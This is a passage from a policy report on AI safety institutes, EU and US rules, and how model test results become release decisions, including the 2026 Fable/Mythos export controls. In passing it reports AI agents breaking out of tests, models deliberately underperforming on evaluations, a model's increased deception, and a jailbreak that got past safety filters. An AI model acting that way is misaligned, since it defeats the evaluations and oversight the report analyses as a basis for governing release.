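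The third reply is that the Act and the Code of Practice require providers of covered models to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. On this reading, the Commission would examine whether the provider of a model that reached the market had taken the risk of escape seriously, rather than punish the test itself. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

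This is probably the Commission's best argument, but it works only for models that are released. A developer that built a highly dangerous model and never sold it could avoid the duty. Pistillo argues that the Act applies once a company starts using a system internally, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. This would close part of the gap. He accepts that systems made and used solely for scientific research are exempt, as is testing before internal use. The phrase "in the Union" may also limit the Act's reach, since a developer could keep the system at its offices in California.

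The duty to report incidents raises the same problem. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Herbosch sits on the Commission's scientific panel, so these doubts don't come from an opponent of the law.

Lawmakers could settle the matter by ending the exemption whenever a test affects computers the developer neither owns nor has permission to use. Ordinary research would stay exempt, but a developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by keeping a model unreleased.

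### Institutes elsewhere

No other country has an institute comparable in size to the British one. The table lists the sizes governments announced at launch or in 2025, so some may be out of date.

| Country | Host body | Size | Powers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | A few dozen staff | None over developers | Guides to evaluation and to attack testing |
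| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which the state funds | About 30 staff planned | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Risk evaluation and policy research |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre | None | Test methods, including tests in Asian languages |
| Canada | Federal innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | None | Research grants and projects at the National Research Council |
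| India | Electronics and IT ministry, through the IndiaAI Mission | A network of universities and other partners | None | Tools to detect deepfakes and reduce bias |
| Germany | No dedicated institute in 2025; the Federal Office for Information Security does related work | Part of a large cyber agency | Can warn the public about insecure products | Guidance on the security of AI systems |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | A coalition that includes Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of AI | None; the internet regulator approves public AI services | Research and representing China abroad |

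Canada's institute receives C$10 million a year (about US$7 million), less than half of CAISI's present budget. An institute of that size cannot test every frontier model, and repeating UK AISI's work would make little sense. It can do more by specialising. Singapore, for example, tests how models behave in languages that British and American testers rarely cover, and India studies harms that are already common there.

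Germany can do without a large institute because the AI Office oversees general-purpose models for the whole EU. China has the clearest separation between working with foreign institutes and regulating companies. Its association deals with foreign institutes but has no authority over companies, and the regulator that approves AI services is not part of the association. Foreign officials who reach an understanding with the association therefore cannot assume that the regulator will act on it.

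### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. Wikipedia's *UK AI Safety Institute* lists Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU as participants. Kenya had joined by the time the network first met, in San Francisco that November. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. India and China are not members.

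Its joint tests check whether different institutes get the same result when they test the same model. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. Singapore and Japan then led a larger exercise in ten languages, with native speakers checking how an AI grader marked the answers. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the AI grader's marks were not reliable enough to use without human checks. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

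These exercises are useful preparation, but they have not given the network a say in any model's release. The first two used open-weight models, which every institute could run without permission. Developers share unreleased models with one government at a time, and that government cannot freely pass them on. Close cooperation therefore tends to happen between pairs of institutes. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 together, and UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods.

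### Access, pay and independence

Claude Mythos Preview allows a rare direct comparison of how quickly different institutes get access to a model. UK AISI had tested it by April 2026, although it had no legal right to access. The EU sought access for months, and Anthropic agreed only in June. UK AISI's skill and good relationship with Anthropic seem to have counted for more than the EU's prospect of legal power. But this is a single case, and the EU could not yet compel providers to give access. Anthropic may also have hesitated because the AI Office was about to become its regulator. The next few major releases will be a better test, since the Commission can now set a deadline and fine a provider that misses it.

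If a developer refuses to cooperate, UK AISI can do little, while the Commission can demand the model's weights. But the Commission then needs people who know what to look for in them, and UK AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's safety unit has staff in total. Higher pay at UK AISI probably explains part of the difference. UK AISI also started earlier, can recruit more widely and has a narrower job, so the comparison cannot show how many more experts the AI Office would attract by raising salaries.

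Neither body is independent of politics. UK AISI answers to a minister who wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The AI Office is exposed to trade disputes. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law. A statute gives the AI Office firmer legal protection than UK AISI has, but a commissioner could still decide that a fine is not worth a trade war. Outsiders have the best chance of noticing such a decision if results are published regularly, and so far UK AISI has published much more about individual models than the AI Office has.

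None of this shows which arrangement makes people safer. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked closely with UK AISI and were subject to the EU's rules, yet agents from both companies broke out of their tests. Nobody knows how many worse incidents the institutes prevented. Without describing any flaws, each institute could at least publish how many serious ones it reported, how many the developer fixed before release and how long the fixes took.

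## How a test result becomes a regulatory decision

UK AISI found in December that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened network by itself. To decide whether anyone should restrict the model, for how long and on whose authority, officials also need a decision rule that links test results to actions in advance. In June 2026 the American government restricted models from two companies without a published rule, and it has kept secret the rule it wrote afterwards.

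### The choices inside a decision rule

Suppose a law contained this rule on hacking:

- A model is covered if, with its safeguards off, it completes a hardened cyber range in at least five of ten runs.
- The developer of a covered model must show that its safeguards withstand 200 hours of attack by outside experts.
- CAISI has 30 days to check the evidence and can extend that once, by 15 days. If it still has not finished, the developer may release the model.
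- If the safeguards fail, only vetted defenders may use the model for the next 60 days.
- CAISI's director decides and publishes the reasons, and the developer can appeal to a court.

This rule is hypothetical, and lawmakers could reasonably change any part of it. For example, its threshold of five successes in ten runs can misclassify a model in either direction. A model with a long-run success rate of 30% has a 15% chance of reaching the threshold, and a model with a rate of 60% has a 17% chance of falling short. More runs would make both errors less likely. If officials can't do more runs, they have to decide which error they would rather make.

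The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Under the hypothetical rule, a developer that cannot find qualified attackers to test its safeguards cannot release the model widely. If CAISI instead had to prove that the safeguards were weak, it would lack the evidence to stop the release.

Cases can also be decided by default, when a deadline passes before officials reach a decision. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises this problem with Executive Order 14409. Nobody outside government knows what happens if the order's 30 days end before officials have finished testing, or while they and the developer still disagree about a fix. The process is voluntary, so the developer can apparently go ahead, but it may face retaliation.

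The remedy should depend on the problem the test finds. If a filter is weak, the developer can improve it. If a model finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them, it helps to give defenders a head start. For an open-weight model with dangerous knowledge of biology, the only decision that matters is whether to publish the weights.

Choosing who decides is harder because the head of a testing institute understands the results, but a minister answers to voters and is better placed to weigh the economic and diplomatic consequences. Lawmakers could split the decision by having the institute determine whether a model has crossed the threshold and the minister choose from a short list of remedies. The minister could still decline to act on an alarming result but could not change the institute's finding.

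### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and safety cases

The hypothetical rule uses a capability threshold, a level of skill at which duties begin. Testers can check fairly directly whether a model reaches that level, but the level is somewhat arbitrary because five successes in ten attempts on a simulated network do not correspond to any known amount of damage.

A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can use this figure because they have decades of data on how parts fail. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe by its size but attaches no probability to it.

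For AI, estimates of the probability of harm are mostly guesswork. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a new model would raise that chance to 0.3%. The model then adds about 0.04 expected attacks a year (20 × 0.002), or one every 25 years. If only five groups try, it adds one every 100 years. A laboratory trial could improve the estimates of these success rates, but no test of the model can measure how many groups are trying. Regulators would therefore do better to use a risk threshold to guide how they set capability thresholds, and to base individual decisions on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure capabilities.

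A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the case and the regulator looks for holes in it. For a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, the main claim might be that offering it through an API will not noticeably raise the risk of a blackout. The developer could not argue that the model lacks the skill, so the case would rest on other claims:

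1. The safeguards block nearly all requests for help with an attack.
2. Monitoring detects the remaining attackers before they do serious damage.
3. Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without these protections.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as attacks on the safeguards by outside experts, trials of the monitoring with staged intrusions, and a security audit. The connections between the claims also need checking. If the safeguards and the monitoring each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 1%. If one trick defeats both, such as splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, they could miss up to 10%.

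A safety case shows a regulator which piece of evidence, if wrong, would invalidate the conclusion. It also takes into account the safeguards on a dangerous model, which a capability threshold alone does not. Its weakness is that its author wants to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was already safe and missed the dangers. A regulator that lacks the staff to challenge a safety case would be better off with a simple threshold.

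### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. The test flags 40 of the dangerous models and 95 of the harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

It clears the other 10 dangerous models along with 855 harmless ones, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

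10 ÷ (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

Most flagged models are harmless because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, perhaps because some recognise the test and deliberately underperform, a flagged model has a 17% chance of being dangerous and a cleared model has a 3.4% chance.

Whether a 30% chance of danger justifies a delay depends on the costs of delaying a harmless model and of releasing a dangerous one. Suppose a 30-day hold costs $200 million, counting the developer's lost sales and what customers and defenders lose by waiting. If a dangerous model would cause $5 billion of harm, and the hold would prevent 40% of it by giving defenders time to repair their systems, the hold would prevent $2 billion of harm. It is worth imposing if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10% ($200 million ÷ $2 billion).

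A flagged model is well above that break-even point and a cleared one well below it. With other amounts of harm, the test may make no difference to the decision:

| Harm from a dangerous model | Break-even chance | If the test catches 80% | If the test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | Release either way | Release either way |
| $2.5 billion | 20% | Hold only if flagged | Release either way |
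| $5 billion | 10% | Hold only if flagged | Hold only if flagged |
| $20 billion | 2.5% | Hold only if flagged | Hold either way |
| $50 billion | 1% | Hold either way | Hold either way |

A more sensitive test is worth paying for because it can settle cases that a weaker one can't. At the bottom of the table, even the more sensitive test is not good enough to justify release, and officials would need either stronger evidence or a cheaper remedy. Suppose stricter filters cost $20 million and prevent 30% of a $5 billion harm. They are worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1.3%, so they are justified for a model that nobody has tested yet.

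Ordinary legal standards fit this calculation badly. If officials had to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, they could not hold a flagged model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, even where a hold is clearly worthwhile. Even a model that passed the better test would fail if developers had to show that the chance was below 1%. A law could require less certainty for a short hold than for a long one, because a mistaken short hold does less harm.

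The same calculation applies when the deadline passes before anyone has finished testing a model. The model still has the starting 5% chance of being dangerous, which justifies a hold if the harm would be $20 billion but not if it would be $5 billion. A sensible law would therefore let developers release the model if its worst effects would be moderate and they could still withdraw it, and would otherwise extend the deadline.

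These probabilities depend on the assumption that 5% of models are dangerous, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If 20% were dangerous, a flagged model would have a 67% chance of being dangerous and a cleared model a 5.3% chance. If officials write down the figure they assume, others can at least challenge it.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners received it. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills.

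Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June officials called Anthropic and, according to a source close to the company, asked it to pull Fable within 90 minutes but gave no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

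Administration officials and sources close to Anthropic disagree about what the evidence showed. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials say that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. A senior official blamed the export control order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Sources close to the company deny that it ever refused to fix anything.

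Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company gave them the same tasks. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but many outside specialists agreed with it. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, dozens of practitioners call the export controls misguided. The government has published nothing to support its stronger claim.

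If Anthropic is right, the order prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have used an older model instead. But officials may have believed on the Friday that anyone could use the full abilities of Mythos, in which case a pause of a day or two to check would have been reasonable. The check did not take long, since Anthropic reported a first comparison with other models the same day, but the controls lasted until 30 June.

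The government responded to a failed filter by restricting access based on nationality, a remedy that did not match the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost access.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions as the letter's legal basis. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

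The law firm sees factual grounds for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners. It also questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.

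Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Three days later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, after what he called "significant progress" in a letter quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The department lifted all the controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A court may therefore never rule on whether the controls were lawful.

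Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the order was necessary. Officials can fairly reply that the order got the vulnerability fixed quickly.

### The request to OpenAI

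OpenAI had shown GPT-5.6 to officials before the order against Anthropic. In late June two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked the company to give the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. No one has published the test results behind that judgement or the level at which a model counts as Mythos-like.

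The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said they could not share details of how the White House approved names.

CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's engineers waited in Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part in the talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the process. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

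In some ways this was a better procedure than the one Anthropic faced. Officials acted before release, so nobody lost a product they already relied on. The delay was only 13 days, and technical staff tested the model before the restriction ended. The staged release also gave defenders a head start, though only 20 organisations got one. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, warned that week that the country would deviate from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

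Officially, there was no authority behind the request. When Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on their releases. That is consistent with the text of the executive order. It also means that OpenAI could not have appealed, since on the government's account there was no decision to appeal.

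### The framework that nobody can read

Reuters reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of its voluntary hacking tests and had invited Anthropic to a meeting about them. A White House official did not immediately say which measures the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

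The campaign group Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group describes the framework as covering only models whose developers keep their code private. If so, it would not apply to an open-weight model like Kimi K3. Conner also asks whether participating developers may still share a model with foreign governments. UK AISI's early access to American models could depend on the answer.

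The lawsuit has produced little. The government released 132 pages in September, but the writer Gary Marcus, who saw them, said they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found in response to a narrowed request, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

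Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the confidentiality of internal advice.
- A draft executive order from 24 May is the only record that the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority. It withheld this as internal advice.
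- Another 28 records, 46 pages in all, are mostly emails telling AI companies which partners may have a model before release. The government says these draw on confidential customer lists.

The emails are dated from 25 June to 17 September. Officials were therefore still approving customers case by case more than two months after the public release of GPT-5.6, when the emergency had ended.

Protect Democracy has a good argument about the framework itself. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) points out that the executive order classifies only the method for measuring a model's hacking skill. Nothing in the order requires secrecy about the review period or how officials choose partners, and the government has already discussed the framework with private companies. The government replies that disclosure could gravely damage national security and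 that it cannot separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

### Two decisions inside companies

Developers make most release decisions themselves. Two from the autumn of 2026 show how differently they can use test results.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

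Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. It released Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5.2, to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

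OpenAI mainly lost time and sales if the worrying result it acted on was a false alarm, but other people could be harmed if the reassuring result Anthropic acted on was wrong. A developer in Anthropic's position needs to show how likely its tests were to detect the ability if the model had it. In the illustrative calculation, halving that likelihood nearly tripled the danger that remained after the model passed.

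The tests also differed in kind. A model that deceives testers has already done something wrong, although perhaps only under artificial conditions. Deciding whether a model has crossed a biology threshold also requires judging what a person could do with its help, and experts looking at the same scores can disagree about that.

The reports do not mention an official who made the decision in either case. OpenAI gave up an imminent product launch, which is some evidence that internal standards can bind a company. But the public learned of that decision mainly because a newspaper reported it, and outsiders cannot tell how often a developer has seen similar results and released the model anyway.

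### What to publish and what to withhold

Some secrecy is necessary. If testers published the flaws they use in hacking tests, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and attackers could exploit them before anyone fixed them. A biology test may contain the dangerous knowledge it is meant to help keep from spreading. Spies would also learn where to find an unrestricted model if the names of trusted partners were published.

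Secrecy lets mistakes go uncorrected, as the dispute over Fable shows. At first the government gave Anthropic only spoken evidence. Once Anthropic had seen the report it believed had led to the order, it could run the same tasks on other models and challenge the government's conclusion. If officials had shown the company the evidence before acting, they might have avoided much of the disruption.

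When regulators keep their reasons secret, people may also suspect their motives. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional. When the Commerce Department acted in June without giving public reasons, some people suspected that it was continuing the feud, which allies of the administration denied. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* argues that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models have similar weaknesses.

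Most of a decision rule gives attackers nothing useful. They gain little from knowing who decides, how long a review may last or which court hears an appeal. The sensitive material is mainly in the tests, so a government could sort its information like this:

| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| The dangers covered, a plain description of each threshold, the deadlines, the available remedies and the decision-maker | Everyone, before the first decision |
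| Test questions, working exploits and marking keys | Testers and cleared reviewers |
| Full results for a model, with the evidence behind any restriction | The developer, oversight committees in Congress and a court if the developer appeals |
| A summary of the result, the action taken and the reasons | Everyone, within a few weeks |
| Names of trusted partners | Oversight committees; the public sees the selection criteria and the number of partners |

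If thresholds are published, developers might keep a model's test score just below them. The rule has still worked if a company does this by making the model worse at hacking. If the company instead trains the model to do badly only on the test, the best defence is to keep the questions secret and change them regularly.

Software security already combines public criteria with private details. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System is a public method for rating how serious a flaw is, and researchers can use it while the flaw itself remains secret. Anthropic is drafting something similar for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

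1. How much does it add to what existing tools can already do?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can other people find it?

Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first two questions, going by Anthropic's account. It might have scored higher on the third, because it amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. With an agreed scale, officials and the company could at least have spent that Friday arguing about particular scores rather than whether Anthropic was taking the problem seriously.

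Comparing a jailbroken model with the tools already available can miss a gradual increase in danger, because those tools improve with every release. Each new model could score low even if the small increases add up to a large one. Regulators would also need a fixed reference point, such as the tools available in a particular year. They should not let companies alone set the scale for scoring the danger of their own products.

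Publishing criteria would also make appeals possible. A developer could argue that its model falls below the threshold or that the remedy is not on the published list. A judge with a security clearance could examine the secret evidence. The FRONTIER Act would put some of this into law for emergency orders by requiring officials to make written findings, which a court could eventually review.

### Finding out which rules work

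Experience alone will take too long to show which rules are best. If about 24 frontier models appear each year, one every 15 days, and 5% are dangerous, there would be about 1.2 dangerous models a year. Researchers would want about 20 dangerous models to tell a test that catches 80% of them from one that catches 40%, and collecting that many would take around 17 years.

Researchers can learn faster from models whose dangers they already know. They could extend UK AISI's auditing game to models with a particular dangerous skill, hidden or not, and roughly estimate how often testers catch those models and how often they flag harmless ones.

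The decisions also need testing. Researchers could give the same file, with the company's name removed, to several panels of officials and assign each panel one of several rules to apply. The evidence from June would make a good first case, with the Amazon report and the results for weaker models in the file. If panels using the same rule reached opposite conclusions, the rule would be too vague. If panels became harsher or more lenient after learning the company's name, the rule would leave too much room for politics.

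Governments could measure the effect of delaying a model's release by varying the length of the delay. When the arguments for and against a delay are about equally strong, officials could randomly give defenders a head start of either 10 or 30 days. They could then count the serious flaws that defenders repaired during each delay and those that attackers exploited after release. If the extra 20 days made little difference over a dozen models, the shorter delay would be the better rule.

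All of this requires officials to write down, before each decision, how likely they think the model is to be dangerous, how much harm they expect and how much of that harm their action will prevent. Nobody has published such estimates for the June restrictions. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the officials misjudged the risk or assessed it well but chose the wrong remedy.
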